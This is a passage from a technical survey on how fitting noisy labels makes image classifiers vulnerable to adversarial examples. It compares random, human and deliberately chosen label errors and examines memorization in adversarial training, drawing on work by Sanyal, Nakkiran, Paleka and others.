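The inequality does not show that fitting noise creates adversarial examples. The lower limit $\sigma^2$ on the test error also applies to the true function, which fits none of the noise. The gap between test and training error comes from a training error that is too low, and the guaranteed gap is largest when $\rho = 0$, meaning there is no attacker.

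When More and colleagues consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the $n^{1/d}$ bound of Wu and colleagues. When they consider only functions with small loss under attack, their bound depends on the perturbation size $\rho$, and they conclude that the required steepness does too. That dependence seems to come from the proof. A function with small loss under attack also has small loss without one, so the bound for $\rho = 0$ also applies to it and is stronger. There is still no theorem that converts the steepness forced by noise into a share of test inputs that an attacker can push into error.

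## Experiments that add wrong labels to the training set

To measure how many test inputs become vulnerable when a real network fits wrong labels, researchers flip some training labels at random, train a network until it fits them, attack it, and repeat with more labels flipped. If nothing else changes, any rise in adversarial risk is an effect of the added noise. Sanyal and colleagues ran such experiments on an artificial task, on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, using ordinary rather than adversarial training.

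### Two digits under pixel noise

The artificial task, toy-MNIST, uses two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. Each example is a copy of one of them with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to every pixel. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples, flipped the labels of a random fraction $\eta$, and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps that raise the loss while keeping the change within a set limit. The attack took 400 steps, with a maximum-norm limit of 64/255, so each pixel could change by up to about a quarter of the range from black to white.

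At a variance of 0.1, the network did not fit the wrong labels, and its standard and adversarial errors both stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, it fitted every label, and its standard error rose with the noise rate. Its adversarial error rose even more.

The variance matters because the true class depends only on the picture under the noise. To label one copy of the 0 differently from the others, the network has to respond to that copy's own noise pattern. With 784 pixels, the squared length of the pattern is about 78 at a variance of 0.1 and 392 at 0.5, while the difference between the two pictures stays the same. At low variance, the noise therefore does little to distinguish the mislabelled copies. Overfitting is still possible, because no two copies are identical and a nearest-neighbour rule would fit every label. Sanyal and colleagues' network did not reach such a fit, but they overstate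 this result when they call overfitting "impossible".

A network that ignores all the wrong labels has a training error of $\eta$, so a lower training error means that it has memorized some of them. The clearest result came at a variance of 0.3, where the network ignored the wrong labels at low noise rates and had zero standard and adversarial error. At higher noise rates, it began to memorize them, and its adversarial error rose rapidly while its standard error stayed very low. In a 2020 preprint of the same paper, Sanyal and colleagues described this pattern at a variance of 1.

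The zero adversarial error at low noise rates shows that the attack cannot succeed just by turning one digit into the other. The two classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, and the network learns one as long as it does not fit the noise.

The standard error can stay low while the adversarial error rises because, as with the minimum-norm interpolator, random changes to the input mostly cancel, while an attacker's changes add up. Suppose that, to fit the wrong labels, the network computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of equal size $w$ and varying signs. At a variance of 0.3, the random noise in a new image typically changes this sum by about $15w$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 64/255, choosing each direction to move the sum the same way, changes it by about $197w$. The attack therefore changes the sum about 13 times as much as the noise does,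 although it changes a typical pixel by less than half as much.

### How far the mislabelled images are from the attacker

Sanyal and colleagues say these results are consistent with their Theorem 1. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but its proof relies on moving each test input onto a mislabelled training point, and the attacker's budget in toy-MNIST is too small for that. At a variance of 0.3 and a noise rate of 10%, about 200 of the roughly 2,000 training copies of the 0 have wrong labels. Even the nearest of these differs from a new copy of the 0 by about 2 in at least one pixel, which is eight times the budget. If pixel values were clipped to the range from black to white, the distance would still be 1, or four times the budget.

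The network's errors must therefore extend well beyond the mislabelled images. Toy-MNIST is simple enough to analyse, and in it we can see the gap between the general theorems and real networks.

To find the mechanism inside the network, Sanyal and colleagues took the activations just before the last layer, the network's learned representation of an input, and projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most. In this projection, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. For example, perturbed 0s that the network now labelled 1 were very near the training 0s mislabelled as 1. Images that are far apart in pixels can thus be close in the learned representation, and a small perturbation can move a test image's representation near that of a mislabelled image the network has fitted.

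Some of this closeness is automatic because the network's last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary. All inputs that it labels 1 lie on the same side, whether they are adversarial examples, mislabelled 0s or genuine 1s. The plot supports the mechanism only if the adversarial 0s lie closer to the mislabelled 0s than to the genuine 1s. Sanyal and colleagues don't report these distances, and two-dimensional projections can make separate groups look close.

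### Stopping before the network fits the noise

The same plots show that by training iteration 20, the network had learned to classify the correctly labelled examples but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160, it had fitted all of them, and there were many more adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that early stopping can make a network more robust by preventing it from fitting noise, which might explain why other researchers have found it useful as a defence.

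The comparison holds the training set and the architecture constant. It shows that wrong labels do not make a network vulnerable if it has not fitted them.

However, the network changes in other ways between iterations 20 and 160. Its weights usually grow, its predictions become more confident, and it can also memorize the pixel noise of correctly labelled images. In the linear classifier of Chen, Cao and Gu, memorizing that noise accounted for most of the lost distance from the decision boundary. To separate these effects from the fitting of wrong labels, we would need to train a second network for 160 iterations on correct labels only. If it stayed robust, longer training alone could not explain the first network's loss of robustness.

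The comparison between noise rates has a similar weakness in toy-MNIST. Training continues until the network fits every label, and wrong labels take longer to fit, so a higher noise rate probably also means longer training. The experiment on the full MNIST dataset avoids this problem because every network trains for 60 epochs.

### Black and white squares

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave an even simpler example a year before Sanyal and colleagues. The images have 3,072 coordinates, like CIFAR-10 photographs, and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1). Each coordinate has random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

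A simple classifier that averages all the coordinates and checks whether the result is positive can solve this task and withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 under the maximum norm. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on 10,000 of these images for 20 epochs. It reached a training accuracy of 99.9%, so it had fitted almost all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost all test images. That is one ninetieth of what the simple classifier withstands and a tenth of the largest noise in each coordinate.

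Nakkiran reports that the example needs both kinds of noise. Without wrong labels, colour predicts every label, so the classifier has nothing else to fit. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so no classifier could give some of them a different label. Stopping after one epoch (about 78 updates) also gave a robust classifier.

Theorem 1 explains part of this result. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each coordinate, so one ball of radius 0.1 contains all the white images and another contains all the black ones. With two balls, 10% noise and 95% confidence, the theorem requires only

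$$m \ge \frac{2}{0.1}\,\log\frac{2}{0.05} \approx 74$$

training images. Any classifier that fits that many is vulnerable on every input at a budget of 0.2, however it was trained.

But Nakkiran's attack used a budget of 0.01. At that budget, the balls have a radius of 0.005, and it takes about $10^{3997}$ of them to cover the white images. The nearest white image with a wrong label is about 0.19 away from a typical test image, so the attacker can move the test image only about a twentieth of the way there. The theorem explains the vulnerability at 0.2, but the vulnerability at 0.01 must come from the way the ResNet18 fits the noise.

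Nakkiran correctly argues that a network needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit the wrong labels, but fitting them does not require a slope as steep as the one he found. If the network's score is 1 for a correctly labelled white image and −1 for a mislabelled one up to 0.2 away, the slope between them has to be at least 10. At that slope, a perturbation of 0.01 changes the score by 0.1, which would not flip a confident prediction. Flipping a prediction with a score of 1 by a perturbation that small requires a slope of 100. On these assumptions, the trained network was about ten times as steep as it had to be.

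Nakkiran was responding to Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that adversarial examples often exploit "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. The squares have no such patterns, because their only useful information is their colour, which a small perturbation cannot reverse. Nakkiran therefore considers the adversarial examples for the squares "bugs", meaning faults of the trained classifier rather than properties of the data.

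In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the squares show that overfitting a finite training set can produce adversarial examples. They added that standard networks trained on the squares are not vulnerable as long as there is no label noise or overfitting. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that correcting bugs such as fitted noise would not remove those examples. The two sides therefore agree that fitting wrong labels can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but the squares do not show how often this is the cause in real image data.

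### A direction in which the data barely vary

Paleka and Sanyal used a much smaller dataset, which let them plot where a network becomes vulnerable. Their inputs have three coordinates. The first runs from 0 to 1 and determines the true class, which changes at 0.5. The second varies moderately, and the third barely varies at all. They drew 50 training points and made a copy of this training set with 10% of the labels flipped. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on each version for 350 epochs, and all the networks fitted every label. Training time was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain a difference between them, whereas it might in the early-stopping experiment.

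When the training set contained wrong labels, the network assigned almost every point to one class if the third coordinate was set to 0.04 and to the other class if it was set to −0.04. The data lie close to zero in this coordinate, so an attacker with a budget of about 0.04 can flip the prediction on practically every input by changing that coordinate alone. Paleka and Sanyal found this pattern in three independent runs.

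If the network had erred only at the five mislabelled points, far fewer inputs would have been vulnerable, because the inputs within 0.04 of those points in the plane of the first two coordinates make up at most about 10% of the data. Most of the vulnerability therefore comes from a direction in which the training data hardly vary, not from small regions around the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal compare this with the T-shaped regions in their Theorem 7, where the bar of the T lies outside the data.

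The third coordinate does not help predict the true class, but it can help the network separate a mislabelled point from its correctly labelled neighbours. The pixel noise in toy-MNIST and in the black and white squares plays the same role. If networks generally use such directions to fit wrong labels, this would explain why an attack can succeed without moving an image close to a mislabelled one. The evidence is limited to artificial data, and in this last case to plots of networks trained on 50 points.

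### Random labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues also added noise to complete datasets. For MNIST, they replaced a fraction of the training labels, picked at random, with random labels and trained a network with four convolutional layers. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19. They call the fraction of replaced labels the noise rate. Both datasets have ten classes, so about a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, and a noise rate of 10% means that about 9% of labels are wrong.

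For every dataset and architecture, adversarial error rose sharply with the noise rate at a fixed perturbation budget, while standard error rose much more slowly. On MNIST, the results hardly varied between runs. The three architectures produced similar curves, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one design.

Paleka and Sanyal read two points off the DenseNet121 curves. Adversarial error was about 80% in both of these cases:

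| Share of CIFAR-10 labels replaced | Perturbation budget (maximum norm) | Budget in grey levels (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | about 1 |
| 70% | 0.001 | about 1/4 |

These budgets are very small. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding would remove a perturbation of 0.001 when the image was saved. The common budget of 8/255 is about eight times the larger of the two.

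The 10% case is more informative than the 70% case. At 70%, the network probably misclassifies many photographs without any attack, since Zhang and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-10 climbs steadily as the share of random labels grows. Adversarial error includes those mistakes, so we have to subtract the standard error to get the share of images that the network misclassifies only after an attacker perturbs them. Sanyal and colleagues observed that standard error grows much more slowly than adversarial error, which implies that this share also increases with the noise, at least over part of the range.

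PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured adversarial error is a lower bound on the true one.

Sanyal and colleagues assigned the wrong labels at random, so these labels are not concentrated among blurred or unusual photographs. If they had mislabeled only images that annotators find confusing, the difficulty of those images could have caused the vulnerability. Random replacement rules this out, so the rise in adversarial error is good evidence that added noise causes vulnerability in ordinary image classifiers. However, the result applies to uniform noise, and human mistakes at the same rate may do less harm.

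The same design cannot identify why a network is vulnerable before anyone adds noise. Suppose a network's adversarial error is 50% with the original labels and 80% after researchers replace 10% of them. The replaced labels are responsible for the additional 30 points. The first 50 could come from mistakes already in the dataset, useful but fragile features, the network's inductive bias or a combination of these, and each explanation is compatible with the same rising curve. This problem does not arise in toy-MNIST or the black and white squares, where networks that do not fit noise are robust. CIFAR-10 networks are already vulnerable with the original labels, so the experiment measures only how much additional noise increases their vulnerability.

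## Random, human and deliberately chosen label errors compared

Sanyal and colleagues measured the harm from random label errors. Annotators' mistakes and deliberately chosen flips are distributed differently, so they may do different amounts of harm at the same noise rate. Paleka and Sanyal's results suggest that random errors do nearly as much harm as the worst possible choice of flips, and that human errors can do much less.

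### Choosing which labels to flip gains little

Theorem 5 of Paleka and Sanyal compares random label noise with a poisoner who chooses which training points to mislabel so that as many test inputs as possible lie within $\rho$ of a wrong label. According to the theorem, if the poisoner flips $\ell$ labels, about $\ell\log\ell$ random flips do nearly as much damage when the perturbation budget is $2\rho$ instead of $\rho$. At a fixed noise rate, getting this many random flips requires a training set larger by a factor of about $\log\ell$.

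The doubled budget comes from the same geometry as in Theorem 1. The inputs that one of the poisoner's flips makes vulnerable lie in a ball of radius $\rho$, so an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can reach any random wrong label in that ball from everywhere in it. (We assume here that the classes are more than $2\rho$ apart, so that each ball contains only one class.)

Random flips must therefore land in each of the poisoner's balls at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem. Collecting all of $\ell$ equally likely coupons takes about $\ell\log\ell$ random draws, because late draws mostly repeat coupons that the collector already has. Suppose the poisoner uses 100 equally likely balls that together contain all the data. The poisoner needs 100 flips to make every input vulnerable. With 100 random flips, about 63 of the balls contain a wrong label, and with 230 flips about 90 do.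 Hitting all of them takes 519 random flips on average.

The poisoner could also flip labels in thinly populated regions, which random noise would probably miss. But few test inputs lie there either, so such flips gain little. Paleka and Sanyal give this as the main idea of the proof. We can put a number on it. If a ball contains a share $p$ of the data, $k$ random wrong labels all miss it with probability at most $e^{-kp}$, so the expected loss from that ball is at most $p\,e^{-kp}$. This is never more than $1/(ek)$, whatever $p$ is. Over $\ell$ balls, random noise therefore falls short of the poisoner by at most

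$$\frac{\ell}{e\,k}$$

in expected adversarial risk. About 370 random flips come within 10 percentage points of 100 chosen ones, even if the balls differ greatly in size.

Doubling the attacker's budget is a larger concession than it looks, because it multiplies the volume within reach by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. For raw images, which have thousands of dimensions, an attack with budget $2\rho$ may reach wrong labels that are far out of reach at $\rho$. Like the covering arguments on which Theorem 2 rests, the theorem is also limited by its need for wrong labels close to the test inputs.

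The comparison also leaves out how a particular model fits its data. A poisoner who knows the training method could choose flips that it handles badly. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Flips chosen by an adversary could corrupt these classifiers even when the training method was designed to resist noise. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that strategically chosen flips can have a stronger effect than random ones. These attacks mostly aim to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they don't contradict Theorem 5, but they show that some kinds of damage depend on more than the noise rate.

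### When the same number of errors does far less harm

Theorem 5 limits how much more harmful than random noise an arrangement of errors can be, but there is no matching limit on how much less harmful it can be. In Proposition 6, Paleka and Sanyal consider data with $A$ common groups and $B$ rare ones, where all the wrong labels fall in the rare groups. An interpolating classifier can then have an adversarial risk of only about $A/B$, at a noise rate where uniform noise would make the risk large.

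To see where this ratio comes from, suppose the common groups share half the data equally and the rare groups share the other half. Each group is small enough that one wrong label makes all of it vulnerable, and the groups are too far apart for an attacker to move an input from one to another. A common group contains $1/(2A)$ of the data, so it takes $2A$ random wrong labels to give each common group one on average. If the same $2A$ wrong labels all fall in rare groups, each of them affects at most $1/(2B)$ of the data, and together they affect at most

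$$2A \times \frac{1}{2B} = \frac{A}{B}.$$

With $A$ = 10 and $B$ = 1,000, each common group contains 5% of the data and each rare group 0.05%. A training set of 2,000 examples with 1% noise has about 20 wrong labels. Under uniform noise, each common group has a 63% chance of containing at least one, so the expected adversarial risk of any interpolating classifier is at least 32%. If all 20 wrong labels are in rare groups, the risk can be as low as 1%.

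Confining errors to rare groups helps only while most of those groups have none, so this protection depends on the size of the training set. With 300,000 examples and the same 1% noise, 3,000 labels are wrong, an average of three per rare group. About 95% of the rare groups then contain at least one wrong label, and the adversarial risk is at least 47%.

The protection also depends on inductive bias. By Proposition 6, a classifier with low adversarial risk exists, but training may not find it. A network could still be vulnerable on common images if it fits a rare mislabelled image by changing its predictions far from that image, as Paleka and Sanyal's small networks did on data with a nearly constant coordinate.

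### Networks trained on annotators' mistakes

To test real annotation errors, researchers need both the annotators' labels and the correct ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) provided both for the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the images, and counted a label as wrong when it differed from the official one.

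CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are new sets of labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image, and a majority vote gave labels that were wrong 9.03% of the time. When all three workers disagreed, one of their labels was picked at random. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image (Paleka and Sanyal mistakenly say three), and 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, on three versions of each dataset: one with the original labels, one with the human labels, and one with uniform label noise at the same rate as the human errors. They trained each network until it interpolated the training data, then attacked it with PGD under the maximum norm.

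The networks were less vulnerable when trained with human label noise than with uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, although about 4,500 of its 50,000 labels were wrong. The damage to these networks therefore depended on more than the noise rate.

The majority vote may have contributed to the CIFAR-10 result. Individual workers' labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, about twice as often as the labels after the vote. If workers had made their errors independently on random images, about 44% of the images would have received at least one wrong label, but 40.2% did. Errors were therefore somewhat more concentrated on difficult images than chance would predict, but many were made by one worker on an image that the other two labelled correctly. The vote removes those errors and keeps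 the cases where at least two workers were wrong. A dataset with one label per image, like CIFAR-100N, retains both kinds of error.

### Rare images or easily confused classes

Paleka and Sanyal explain the result using Feldman's long tail of rare subpopulations. If annotators mostly mislabel rare images, few test images lie near the mistakes, as in Proposition 6. As evidence, they report that the images annotators mislabelled have higher memorization scores than others.

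This is evidence about the images only if the scores come from training on the original labels, because a wrong label by itself tends to raise a score. Even then, an image with a high score may not be rare. If a photograph of a truck looks very much like a car, a network trained without it will probably call it an automobile, while a network trained with it learns to call it a truck. The photograph therefore gets a high memorization score, even though many images of cars and trucks may lie close to it.

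Human errors could do little harm because they fall between similar classes. Wei and colleagues found that annotators often confused trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals. In CIFAR-100N, about 20% of snake and worm images carried the other class's label. A network trained on perfect labels is probably already vulnerable on a snake that looks like a worm, so mislabeling that image adds few newly vulnerable inputs. Uniform noise, by contrast, can label an ordinary snake "streetcar" and create an error among images that were previously safe.

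Two other studies of human uncertainty fit this explanation. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H, which records how many people chose each class for every CIFAR-10 test image. As networks became more accurate, a larger share of their remaining mistakes was on images that people disagreed about. Some ambiguous images thus cause errors even without wrong training labels, though most images in the dataset are not very ambiguous.

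In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on these distributions of human answers instead of a single label per image, and the classifiers became more robust to adversarial attacks. If a tenth of the annotators call a truck an automobile, the network can learn from their answers how close the picture is to the other class. Answers counted as errors can therefore contain useful information. The experiment doesn't show that interpolating human errors improves robustness, because that would mean fitting one wrong label with full confidence.

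Some of the human labels counted as wrong are defensible. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 images that show two of the classes at once, such as a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but annotators tend to choose "man". Random noise at a rate of 40.2% contains far fewer defensible labels, so the CIFAR-100 comparison probably matched the human labels with noise that contained more real errors.

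### Errors that form clusters

Human errors, unlike random ones, are also clustered. Wei and colleagues used the features of a trained network to divide each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images. The pattern of wrong labels differed between groups within a class far more than expected by chance. The mistakes annotators make therefore depend on the kind of image as well as its true class.

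In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) compared human label errors, taken from one worker's label per image, with synthetic errors that swapped the same classes equally often but fell on random images within each class. For each kind of noise, they estimated memorization scores by Feldman and Zhang's method, using 1,500 networks.

A network sometimes predicted an annotator's wrong label even when it had not trained on that image. This happened more often with human errors than with synthetic ones. When Lim and colleagues mapped the images with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, some of these wrong labels formed tight clusters. For example, a cluster of deer had often received the label "horse". The network had learned the mistake as a pattern, so these wrong labels needed little memorization. (Some of the deer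 looked more like moose, so the official label may have been wrong too.)

This finding complicates the explanation based on rare images, because an error that many similar images share is not an isolated mistake in the tail of the data. Overall, though, a smaller share of human errors than of synthetic ones had low memorization scores, which agrees with Paleka and Sanyal's observation.

Clustering can reduce adversarial risk by itself, because wrong labels that are close together make many of the same inputs vulnerable. In the earlier one-dimensional example with 100 training points, ten wrong labels at regular intervals gave a nearest-neighbour classifier an adversarial risk of 100% at $\rho = 0.05$. If the ten errors instead form a single block away from the ends, the misclassified interval has width 0.1 and inputs within 0.05 of either side are also vulnerable, so the adversarial risk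 is 20%.

### Why human noise can still be worse for accuracy

On unperturbed test images, human noise does more damage than some synthetic noise at the same rate. Wei and colleagues trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 with standard methods and compared the human labels with synthetic errors that swapped the same classes equally often:

| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy on unperturbed test images |
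|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 92.9% |
| Synthetic, same class confusions | about 9% | 92.1% |
| Human, majority vote | 9.03% | 87.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the difference between human and synthetic labels was only 1.2 points.

In the one-dimensional example, grouping the wrong labels together reduces accuracy but improves robustness. Suppose a classifier returns the recorded label at each training point and the majority label of the five nearest training points everywhere else. If the ten wrong labels are spread out, the vote gives the correct label everywhere except at those ten points, so the standard risk is zero. But almost every input lies within 0.05 of a wrong label, so the adversarial risk is nearly 100%. If the ten errors form a block, the vote gives the wrong label inside it. The standard risk rises to about 10%, while the adversarial risk falls to about 20%.

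A network trained on human labels therefore starts at a disadvantage under attack, because its standard error is already higher. If Paleka and Sanyal's networks lost as much accuracy as those of Wei and colleagues, that loss alone would add about five percentage points to their adversarial error. This makes the near-equality that Paleka and Sanyal found on CIFAR-10 more notable.

Later studies of image-dependent noise have mostly measured accuracy or tested methods designed to avoid fitting wrong labels. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) compared three kinds of simulated noise when classifying aerial and satellite images. Accuracy fell least under uniform noise, more under image-dependent noise, and most under noise that depended only on the class.

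*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024) tested training methods on CIFAR-10 with both wrong labels and perturbed images in the training data. The best performance of existing methods averaged 76.1% when the wrong labels depended on the image and 79.3% under uniform noise. The paper's own method almost closed this gap, with 84.2% and 84.7% respectively. These figures are consistent with Paleka and Sanyal's result, since the methods are designed not to interpolate the noise and the figures measure performance on normal data.

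### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Uniform and human noise differ both in which images have wrong labels and in which wrong classes they receive. Paleka and Sanyal changed both at once. Four training sets with the same noise rate would separate the two:

| | Wrong class that annotators would choose | Wrong class picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Images that annotators mislabelled** | Human noise | Not yet tested |
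| **Images picked at random** | Synthetic noise with the same class confusions | Uniform noise |

If human errors are mild because they fall on rare images, the images that annotators mislabelled should remain relatively harmless when given random wrong classes, and labelling ordinary trucks "automobile" should be about as harmful as uniform noise. If class similarity matters more, the results should be reversed. The training sets for the lower-left cell already exist, because Wei and colleagues used them to measure accuracy, but no adversarial comparison of all four cells appears to have been published.

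The networks would need to train for the same number of epochs and fit every label. Researchers would also have to report error on unperturbed images separately, since human noise reduces accuracy as well. To test whether clustering matters, they could use Lim and colleagues' synthetic noise, which flips the labels of whole groups of similar images, and vary the group size while keeping the noise rate and the wrong classes fixed. So far, researchers have used this method to test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 35% noise, several training methods were 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate with clustered errors than with errors placed near a network's decision boundary.

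A result from adversarial training comes close to the untested cell. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied hard examples, which are those a network most often gets wrong during training. Giving these examples random labels left robustness unchanged. Random labels on typical images do reduce robustness in ordinary training, which suggests that it matters which examples are mislabeled. However, adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorizing them, even when their labels are correct. The random labels may have done no further harm because training on the original labels was already harmful.

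## Rare examples, hard examples and what adversarial training memorizes

In experiments with adversarial training, some correctly labelled images also reduce robustness when a network fits them. This is partly unexpected. A network may have to memorize a rare image of a dog just as it memorizes a mislabelled image of a cat, but memorizing the dog should reduce robustness less because its label is right.

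### The training images that robust networks miss

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training image with the largest loss that an attacker can cause there:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In the most common version, PGD training, projected gradient descent searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$. A second version, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image plus a penalty for predicting something different on a perturbed copy. In both versions, fitting a label fully means predicting it everywhere within $\rho$ of the image, which is harder than fitting it at a single point.

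Sanyal and colleagues compared the training images that ordinary and robust networks get wrong. They show several mislabelled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fitted the wrong labels, but PGD training and TRADES fitted none of them. A few selected images cannot show how often this happens.

The robust networks also missed images with correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues measured each training image's self-influence, Feldman and Zhang's estimate of the memorization score. The images that an adversarially trained network missed had high self-influence, so an ordinary network could classify them only by memorizing them. High self-influence alone does not show whether a label is right, but they also found pairs of similar images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that the robust network misclassified and the ordinary network got right. Memorizing a wrong label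 would not help with a correctly labelled test image, so these pairs suggest that the images belong to rare subgroups.

Missing such images lowers accuracy on unperturbed data. For a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 81.62% with adversarial training at a Euclidean budget of 1.0. Sanyal and colleagues attribute only part of this 13.6-point loss to the unmemorized images. They are probably right, because removing all the high-scoring images from ImageNet lowered the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's networks by only 3.4 points, although the datasets differ.

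### Adversarial training fits most of the noise

Robust training ignored only about an eighth of the wrong labels in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on the full MNIST dataset, although they conclude that it ignores label noise. They gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 training images, which made about 8,100 labels wrong. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, failed to fit 997 labels, of which 994 were wrong.

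If wrong labels were no harder to fit than correct ones, only about 135 of the 997 would have been wrong. So adversarial training does resist wrong labels in particular. But 994 is only about 12% of 8,100, so the network apparently fitted the other 7,100 or so wrong labels. The published version of the paper has the same counts, and its list of contributions includes the more careful claim that robust training avoids overfitting "(some) label noise".

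Sanyal and colleagues link the result to their Theorem 1, but the theorem does not require a robust network to leave any of these labels unfitted. Two different labels conflict under adversarial training only if the regions around their images overlap, which happens when the images lie within $2\rho$ of each other. At a budget of 0.3, no pixel can then differ by more than 0.6. Two handwritten digits almost always have some pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore fit almost all the wrong labels and still keep its prediction constant around each training image.

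A wrong label that a network fits through adversarial training can do more harm than one it fits through ordinary training. The adversarially trained network gives the wrong answer throughout a ball of radius $\rho$ around the mislabelled image, so an attacker who can move an input by up to $\rho$ can cause an error from anywhere within $2\rho$ of that image. An ordinary network might err only at the image itself, in which case only inputs within $\rho$ of it are vulnerable. For raw images, few test inputs lie within either distance.

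To test how much noise adversarial training can fit, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, with a maximum-norm perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even on perturbed images. PGD training did not converge, although the two methods perform similarly on true labels. Changing the architecture, the optimizer, the number of attack steps or the budget did not make it converge.

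They trace the difference to unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the worst-case loss at an image and $L$ the ordinary loss. Suppose that moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights by at most $Kr$. Then, for any two settings of the weights,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\rho K.$$

The last term does not shrink as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ approach each other, because a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. The inequality allows the gradient to change abruptly but does not prove that it does. Measurements on CIFAR-10 networks confirmed that it does in PGD training. TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the unperturbed images first. In its first 25 epochs, training accuracy rose on unperturbed images but not on perturbed ones. PGD training also fitted the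 random labels when Dong, Xu and colleagues started it with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted to the worst-case loss.

Whether adversarial training fits noise therefore depends on the algorithm and its schedule. A network that has not fitted a wrong label might have done so if trained differently. Even when a network does fit wrong labels, an attack seems to change those predictions more easily than correct ones. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks more resistant to label noise. It also describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that picks out correctly labelled examples by the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction. If one step is enough, the image lies close to a decision boundary, where one would expect to find an isolated wrong label.

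### Noise in datasets with correct labels

Robust overfitting, the late rise in adversarial test error that Rice and colleagues studied in 2020, seems to result from memorizing something harmful. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, test accuracy under attack began to fall rapidly at epoch 100, when the training schedule reduced the step size. At the same point, training accuracy under attack began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images but stayed the same on the 10,000 easiest. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the same change.

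Official CIFAR-10 labels are mostly right, so mislabelled photographs are unlikely to explain a decline this large. Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training produces its own label noise. It perturbs an image but keeps the original label. If the perturbation changes how likely each class is, the label no longer matches the image. Suppose 90% of people would call a photograph a cat and 10% a dog, but after the perturbation the shares are 70% and 30%. The label "cat" then disagrees with a randomly chosen person's answer 30% of the time instead of 10%.

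This account also predicts how test error changes during training. When ordinary networks train on noisy labels for a long time, test error often falls, rises as the network fits the noise, and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Dong, Liu and Shang report the same pattern in adversarial training if it continues for long enough. Robust overfitting would then be the stage when test error rises, and stopping early would help because it ends training before the network fits the noise, as it does in ordinary training with wrong labels.

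The claim that the true label distribution changes is hard to reconcile with the definition of adversarial risk, which assumes that a small perturbation does not change the true label. A person who looks at a photograph perturbed by 8/255 usually sees the same object, so by that standard the copied label is still correct.

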